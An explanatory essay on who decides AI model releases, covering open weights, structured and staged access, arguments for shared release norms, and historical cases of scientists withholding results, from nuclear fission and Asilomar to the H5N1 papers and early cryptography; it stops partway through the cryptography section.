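# Who Decides When an AI Model Is Released: The Case Against Each Developer Deciding Alone, and How Shared Release Norms Form

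## What a release decision is, and the case against each developer deciding alone

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the developer access to it or to the means of building it. A release can be as narrow as letting one university team run an experiment, or as wide as posting a file that anyone can download. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether and how widely to release a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed five years of releases and found no overarching standard for a responsible release and no body charged with writing one. People disagree about whether developers should keep deciding separately, because a release can affect people who never dealt with the developer and because some releases are permanent.

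### Weights, and what a developer can take back

Much of the decision concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A large model has billions of them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by experts from many countries. But the finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it again. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting, but it can also remove the model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests.

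In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that a model file is both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and people use it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can monitor this use and withdraw access. Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, and include vetting applicants, capping the number of requests and blocking accounts that break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from changing or rebuilding the model, since a user who could retrain it could remove its safeguards.

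Publishing a model with a piece missing is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Shevlane pointed out that this left users with either a chatbot that produced nothing or, if they found replacement code online, a fully working one.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most developers who do this withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is usually more accurate than "open source". The benefits are considerable. Researchers can study the model directly, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups that could not afford to train such a model can adapt it to languages that commercial products serve badly. The table condenses a scale of access from the *International AI Safety Report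 2026* and adds a column on reversing a release.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | No |
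| Weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | BLOOM | No |

A developer can take a service offline quickly. Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after people pointed out risks such as its use for disinformation. Withdrawal stops further use of the service but cannot undo harm already done, and a user may already have trained an imitation on the model's answers. A developer cannot switch off a model once people have downloaded its weights. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. A developer that finds a flaw can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

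In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with time or tests between them, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In a restricted release, only selected users get the model. Whether a developer can reverse either kind of release depends on what it has handed over. Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but the weights leaked on 3 March 2023 (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). A leak can therefore turn a restricted release of weights into an open-weight release without anyone having chosen it.

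### Four questions

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a May 2022 paper by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University, broke the release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. It was about foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. An earlier paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), had listed at least five questions, including what process should govern the choice.

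Deciding what to release involves more than the model. Liang and colleagues separated direct assets, which let someone use an existing model, from indirect assets, which help someone understand or build one. Direct assets range from tests the developer runs on a researcher's behalf, to API access, to the model's weights. Indirect assets are papers, code, training data and computing power. On this view, a scientific paper is also a release. A rich and capable organisation could rebuild the model from a paper with enough detail, though in practice papers leave too much out.

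A developer can limit a model to colleagues it already trusts, extend access to people who apply and are approved, or release it to the general public. Wider access brings in a greater variety of outlooks but includes people the developer has less reason to trust. People who are allowed to use a model may still lack the means to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of chips. Renting computers or using a smaller model lowers that barrier.

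The timing depends partly on the model, such as its safety test results, and partly on outside circumstances, such as which comparable models are already available. Liang and colleagues wanted conditions between stages, so that the public would get access only after some time for analysis and after the model had met a safety standard. Their last question is how to release a model, and they treat release as a continuing duty, much like maintaining software. Users need a public way to report failures, and the developer should tell them when it changes or retires a model.

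### Norms, laws, standards and pledges

Liang and colleagues asked for a set of community norms. A release norm is a rule about release that several developers follow and expect one another to follow, whether or not a law requires it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an earlier report from Stanford, placed norms on a continuum from recommendation to requirement. Its example was the model card, a short document on what a model can do and where it fails. Hugging Face encouraged people to fill one out, but few did. Two years later, Solaiman found that many companies included some form of this documentation in their releases, though there was still no enforcement.

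A law binds even developers who disagree with it, and a court or an agency can punish a breach. A standard is a written specification, usually from a recognised body, precise enough to check whether a developer has met it. By 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization had both published standards for AI, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) found no sign that either had addressed the open release of foundation models. A pledge is a company's public promise about its own conduct, and it binds only the companies that make it. The same rule can take each of these forms in turn. A company might pledge to test for biological risks before release, and rivals might copy the practice and come to expect it of one another. A standards body might then specify how to run the test, and a legislature might make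 it compulsory.

### The argument of 2022

Developers' release policies differed widely when Liang and colleagues wrote. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public an API, Microsoft offered one to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues did not expect all developers to agree, but they gave two reasons against each one setting its policy independently.

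One reason Liang and colleagues gave against each developer deciding alone was external risk, the possible harm from a release to people other than the developer and its customers. A single developer that releases a powerful, unsafe model can do widespread harm, however careful the others have been. They allowed that a reader could consider the models of 2022 safe enough for a fairly open release and still see grounds for caution, because development was fast and nobody knew what later models would be able to do.

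Their other reason was that nobody knew how severe the risks were, so developers who did not share their practices would each have to rediscover the same harms. This would also hurt the public, because some harms are discovered only after people have suffered them.

They added that commercial pressure leads firms to invest too little in responsible development, a point they took from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains most. If one cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals' chances fall, so they cut their testing too. The companies finish in much the same order as before, but with riskier products, and all of them are worse off than if they had all kept testing, a situation economists call a collective action problem.

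Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, acknowledged that the argument fails if being first brings no real advantage. Latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its experience of the market, and some studies suggest that they often do better. Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not abandon safety. The answer they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and the market already make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. If that is right, regulation or liability law might serve the same purpose as shared norms.

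Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean only access for outside researchers, and expressly set aside products and tests on users. Later writers extended the argument. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* called on industry or standards bodies to write rules for when developers should share the components of a model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) applied the argument to open weights, where one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another thinks too dangerous to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

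The wider scope makes it more worrying for one developer to decide alone, because a developer can close a research programme with vetted users but cannot undo a mistaken release of open weights. It probably also makes lessons harder to share, because companies with competing products have commercial reasons to keep their risk assessments to themselves.

### Four claims to judge

This reasoning combines four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others: that the risks of release fall on people outside the developer, that developers misjudge those risks, that sharing what they learn lowers the cost, and that a shared process would make better decisions than a developer alone.

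Some of the harm clearly falls on outsiders. When someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent, the victim may not be any company's customer. Companies bear some of the consequences of such failures, through lawsuits and lost reputation, so the question is how much they escape. It also matters how much risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, which is called its marginal risk. The Stanford report of 2021 argued that well-funded attackers could build their own models anyway, and that the harms to weigh were those from people who could use a released model but not make one, such as spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests. It judged that the benefits of release outweighed these harms.

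In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open models did about as well, yet OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk. Several small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable when a developer considers it separately.

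There is good evidence that developers can misjudge a model, because the tests they rely on are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Developers can also be too cautious, but when several could each release a similar model, the one with the most optimistic estimate determines whether it is released, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse.

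The savings from shared lessons are plausible but unmeasured, and Liang and colleagues gave no estimate. The 2021 Stanford report described one obstacle that sharing might remove. A company that adapted a foundation model and found a bias in it had no automatic way to tell the developer, so nobody could collect such reports and see that the fault lay in the original model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found information sharing fragmented.

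The claim about a common process needs the most further support, because showing that developers decide badly does not show that a group would decide well. Liang and colleagues argued that no single organisation has the range of perspectives to foresee the long-term problems. They also appealed to democracy, meaning collective government and not just open access. Shevlane had similarly argued that open release lets each user use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. However, a joint body would have to rely on the same weak tests as the developers, and it could be slow. Even the review board that Liang and colleagues proposed would have left the final decision with the developer.

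Critics also object to shared norms themselves. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warns that norms restricting release may concentrate know-how, and with it power, among the few organisations that already have the strongest models. If every developer follows the same rule, they all repeat any error in it, and there are no differing policies to compare it with. Enforcement is weak because a developer can ignore a norm it dislikes, and companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

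## Scientists agreeing to hold back: nuclear fission, recombinant DNA and bird flu, 1939 to 2025

Scientists faced a version of the release decision long before AI developers did. A physicist or biologist with a dangerous result can usually publish it without anyone's permission, and publication, like an open-weight release, is permanent. At least three times, researchers tried to agree among themselves to withhold results or pause experiments. Physicists tried to keep work on nuclear fission out of print in 1939 and 1940, biologists postponed some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers suspended some of their own in 2012. The physicists' first attempt collapsed within weeks. The later agreements lasted longer, and the reasons bear on whether AI developers could agree to hold back models.

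### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In nuclear fission, a small particle called a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, such as uranium, and splits it. News of the discovery spread in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether fission released neutrons, but if each split released enough of them, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and had wanted secrecy for almost as long. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They regarded secrecy as foreign to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was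 in the form he then had in mind. He had also taken out a patent, hoping to control how others used his work, and they suspected him of wanting to make money from it.

By 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled going with a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to ask why. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi did this by playing down an unlikely danger, while he himself assumed the danger was real and prepared for it.

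Weart found that only two groups, one at Columbia and one in Paris, were then doing the experiment that would show whether fission released neutrons. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) worked with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Either group could publish alone. In a letter of 2 February, preserved in their correspondence, Szilard warned Joliot of bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He did not yet ask for silence, but said that a cable might follow if physicists in America decided to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

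The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi disagreed but said he would abide by the majority's decision, and the group asked the journal to delay publication. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought the French would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read theirs.

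On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The plan relied on participants keeping their word, as there was no other way to enforce it. Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and its organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

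Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission, and that the Washington group was now cooperating. Joliot cabled back that he thought they should publish.

Accounts of why Joliot refused differ. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's account of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot himself told Szilard in a letter of 19 April that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that journals and newspapers had already explained how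 much energy a chain reaction could release. He had a point, since Badash, Hodes and Tiddens found in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939.

Weart collected other motives that Joliot's colleagues later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power research if a rival published first. The proposal also came, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thought they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

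The refusal ended the agreement, though confusion in New York contributed. Fermi and Szilard had left the decision on whether to publish to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department. Pegram decided to publish without knowing how many laboratories had already agreed to hold back. By Szilard's account, he also acted on a mistaken report from Rabi, who had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked. Szilard himself had told the physicist, under a promise of secrecy. One open refusal carried more weight than several private promises because participants in Szilard's scheme had no reliable way to see who else had joined or whether they were keeping to it.

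On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concluded that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The French laboratory had in effect decided for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse, though it was influenced by rivalry as well as by its estimate of the danger. An agreement might have delayed these programmes but probably could not have prevented them, since German chemists had discovered fission themselves and scientists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on it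 by October, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and physicists there kept publishing almost as before. Szilard now tried to persuade individual physicists to hold back their work. He withheld his own paper, completed in February 1940, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. But according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he also drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned the White House that Szilard would publish such a paper unless promised research funds arrived. Szilard also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names.

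One result withheld that spring was the finding by Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, also asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and abandoned carbon for heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

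Personal appeals could not reach scientists who did not realise that their work was dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium, though Turner did not realise this. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

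By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a different arrangement. He worked through the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, and wrote to journal editors. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small committee of physicists and then told the editor whether to print it. The committee could share sensitive papers with a limited number of scientists who needed them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. The Council soon extended the system to other fields of military interest, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating.

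Breit's plan depended mainly on editors, whereas Szilard's plan of 1939 had needed every laboratory to agree. An author who disagreed with the policy, or who had missed the danger as the Berkeley physicists had, still needed an editor's approval to publish. Both plans protected the credit for a discovery, which removed one reason to rush into print. Breit's plan was also easier to organise because it covered only American journals, and Britain, France and Germany already had wartime secrecy.

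The war had also changed opinions. As German troops pursued the remains of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Smyth called the system purely voluntary and very successful, and it was still nominally in effect in June 1945. By then most American physicists had moved into war work and were submitting few papers, so the system was little used. According to a book review in *Inference* (2021), even the scientists who discovered plutonium sent their reports to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war.

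### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1979

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to postpone experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared their appeal with the physicists' attempt of 1939, although the physicists had wanted to conceal results. By 1973 scientists could put recombinant DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which copied it as they multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and biologists feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory carrying resistance to antibiotics or genes from a tumour-causing virus.

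In two earlier episodes, individual scientists had restricted their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed part of an experiment with a monkey virus after a colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. That year Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to send out samples of hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, directed a laboratory that wanted the samples, and he listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis supplied them the next month, but the NIH eventually adopted such precautions, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the NIH when it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA, so the history is partly an account of his own decisions.

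Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee's letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* in July 1974. It asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. It also advised caution with a wider group of experiments, asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting in early 1975. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on potential risk, with little experimental evidence of harm.

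Scientists freely shared the necessary enzymes and methods, so several laboratories could have gone ahead, and nobody had the authority to stop them all. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests. It helped that the appeal came from people who would lose by it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had carried out the first cloning experiments, chose to sign the letter although they were not on Berg's planning committee. It also helped that the request was narrow and that the promised meeting meant scientists would not have to wait indefinitely for a decision.

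About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists in each speciality suspected that outsiders would impose unfair restrictions on their field, and they argued for three days about how to categorise experiments. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court if someone fell ill. One lawyer suggested that even the US secretary of labour might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson wrote that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. Watson and Cohen both voted against it, although they had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen objected to approving a text without seeing its final wording.

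The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced the general pause with a rule that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. It set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Follow ordinary clinical practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench |
| Low | Also limit access to staff and use safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray |
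| Moderate | Also keep air pressure low so that air flows inward, and use organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Also use airlocks, showers and treated waste, with organisms tested to confirm that they cannot spread |

The participants agreed that nobody should yet do experiments that were too dangerous for any available facility, such as work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. For other experiments, precautions would be strictest at the start, and scientists would revise them as they learned more. The participants also promised to share safer strains of bacteria with anyone who wanted them, so no laboratory would keep a safety improvement as an advantage over others.

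An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the agency issued full guidelines, which were stricter. They covered the NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH (1976) planned to send copies to about 25,000 of them and to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures.

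The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its funding. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the guidelines at first bound only NIH-funded researchers. Other federal agencies then agreed to make the scientists they funded follow them too. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to make the few private laboratories in the field comply.

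Critics objected to who had made these decisions. Berg chose the people invited to Asilomar, nearly all of them for their scientific expertise. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference was over. In an open letter whose signatories included molecular biologists, a group called Science for the People argued that scientists in the field were not capable of regulating it wisely alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, later objected that the NIH had a conflict of interest because it would regulate research that it also promoted and funded.

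Critics also thought the scientists had asked too narrow a question. The Asilomar statement is mostly about keeping organisms inside laboratories. It has one sentence on the serious problems that might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and nothing on biological weapons or whether people should alter human genes. The participants had expertise on the narrow question, and it was easier to settle in less than four days. But people outside the conference cared about the other questions, and the argument moved to places where scientists had less control. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to two leading universities, held hearings and set up a committee to inspect laboratories. Between 1976 and 1979 members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, though none became law. In 1978 the government added lay members to the NIH's advisory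 committee. Fredrickson had feared they would not understand the science, but he came to think they had eased the political tension.

The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had produced no harmful effects. No new epidemic has come from the research since. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start; the National Library of Medicine notes that many scientists had expected it to be minimal. Either way, the rules did limited harm to research. Some researchers had to wait for scarce high-security laboratories, but most work could continue, and the NIH could loosen the rules as evidence accumulated.

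### Bird flu, 2011 to 2025

The NIH's rules covered how scientists carried out experiments, but not what to do when the results of a completed experiment might help others cause harm. That problem arose in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people. By the end of that year the World Health Organization had recorded fewer than 600 human cases, but more than half of the patients had died. The virus did not pass easily from person to person.

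Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported making viruses, derived from H5N1, that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human flu. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in the virus health officials should watch for. Both teams had NIH funding. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and either team could have made its results public without the other's consent.

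The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a request before and had no power to enforce it. The journals and authors were willing to consider leaving out the details, provided that scientists and health officials with a legitimate need could still get the full results.

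Nobody had a system for doing that. Officials would have had to decide who could receive the information, including in countries where the virus was circulating. They would then have had to send it abroad without breaking export laws or having to disclose it under freedom-of-information rules. Szilard and Breit had been able to circulate manuscripts because nuclear physics was a small field in which people at the leading laboratories knew one another. By 2012, public health agencies around the world had a claim to see flu research too.

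Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues published a letter, *Pause on Avian Flu Transmission Research*, promising to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. The following month a group made up largely of flu experts met at the World Health Organization and favoured extending the pause and eventually publishing the studies in full.

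The advisory board reversed its position at the end of March, after reading revised papers and hearing new information. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help someone cause harm, and the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. They also considered the lack of any practical way to share the details privately. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the NIH had arranged the meeting to favour publication. His complaint resembled Chargaff's, since the NIH was running the process and had also paid for the research.

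The Dutch government had more direct power than the board. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request to withhold details had delayed publication by several months, but both papers were published in full.

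The pause on experiments lasted much longer than 60 days. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for countries that had decided on safety rules, but said that work in the United States or with US funding should wait until the US government had done the same. No government had ordered the pause, though the researchers had reason to expect restrictions from their funders if they did not stop voluntarily.

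Since then, US policy has relied mainly on research funding, as it did in 1976, and has changed repeatedly. In March 2012, the government told federal agencies to review research on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for possible misuse. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The government asked privately funded scientists to join the pause but could not require them to.

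That pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent body, began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The reviews covered only research that the department itself funded, and they relied on officials and scientists to recognise which proposals needed review, so few proposals reached the reviewers. A broader policy, announced in May 2024, would have covered all federal research funding from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed officials to replace that policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order also directed officials to draw up a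 plan to cover research without federal funding, and to revise the rules on screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Fourteen years after the two papers, the government was still deciding which experiments its rules should cover. This is difficult partly because reviewers must predict what an experiment will produce. If they wait until it has succeeded, as the advisory board had to in 2011, they can restrict only publication, and several people already know the result.

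### What made agreement possible, and what AI developers lack

In each case only a small number of people could do the work. Two laboratories were looking for fission neutrons, and two had produced the flu viruses. The group working on recombinant DNA in 1974 was larger, but its leading members could meet in one room. Small numbers made agreement easier to seek but did not guarantee it, and Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat the 1939 plan. AI developers are in a partly similar position because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. However, these organisations compete across several countries, and an agreement among them would not bind the people who download open weights.

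The longest-lasting arrangements relied on an institution that scientists needed. American physicists needed journals, and biologists needed NIH grants. AI developers have no close equivalent, because they raise money from competing investors and customers and can release a model without a journal's approval. The nearest thing to a journal editor may be a site that hosts model weights, but a developer can post its files elsewhere. The NIH's experience with private laboratories suggests that somebody with regulatory power has to step in where a funder has no leverage.

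Scientists who held back could also still get credit for a discovery, because a journal could record its date without publishing it, and a biologist who postponed an experiment could do it later. A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and proof that it finished first would not bring them back. Joliot, whose group was the one that refused to hold back, worried about money for nuclear power, which is closer to a company's situation than anything in the recombinant DNA case.

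A visible hazard helped persuade scientists to hold back, though the hazard was clearer in some cases than in others. Many American physicists accepted censorship only when France was falling. The flu researchers were working with a virus already known to kill people. The biologists of 1974 had no demonstrated harm to cite, but they could describe a specific accident and name the experiments that might cause it. AI developers can see some harms clearly, such as sexual images of real people, but they disagree about catastrophic risks much as Szilard and Fermi disagreed about a ten per cent chance. The 1974 letter suggests that AI developers could act together without settling that disagreement, if they could name a few kinds of release to postpone and set a date for reconsidering them.

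## How computer security settled on disclosure deadlines, 1977 to 2025

People who look for flaws in software work for universities, rival companies, governments and themselves. They share no funder or journal that could make them hold back a result, and in the 1990s they disagreed openly about whether publishing a flaw protected the public or helped attackers. Many nevertheless adopted the same practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately, then publish after a fix or a deadline. Cryptographers had earlier tried having a government agency review papers before publication. That scheme had official backing from the start but faded within about a decade.

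### Codes and the National Security Agency, 1977 to 1989

Until the 1970s, cryptography was mostly government work. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, handled it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles that underlie modern cryptography. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

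The NSA and Hellman both expected harm. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, described the NSA's fear that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. Hellman thought that businesses and private citizens would need strong codes as they came to rely on computers. He had tried to stay clear of the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid.

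In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing the cryptography papers planned for its upcoming conference might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the National Security Agency. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman that publication was legal, but that he could go to jail if a court disagreed. Hellman presented his students' papers for them that October, and nobody prosecuted him. The same month the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. The Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret or risk two years in prison, then withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

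The government had little chance of forcing researchers to keep quiet. In 1978 the Justice Department concluded in a memorandum that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a new law but found no support for one in Congress. At his request, the American Council on Education brought together mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel to look for a compromise.

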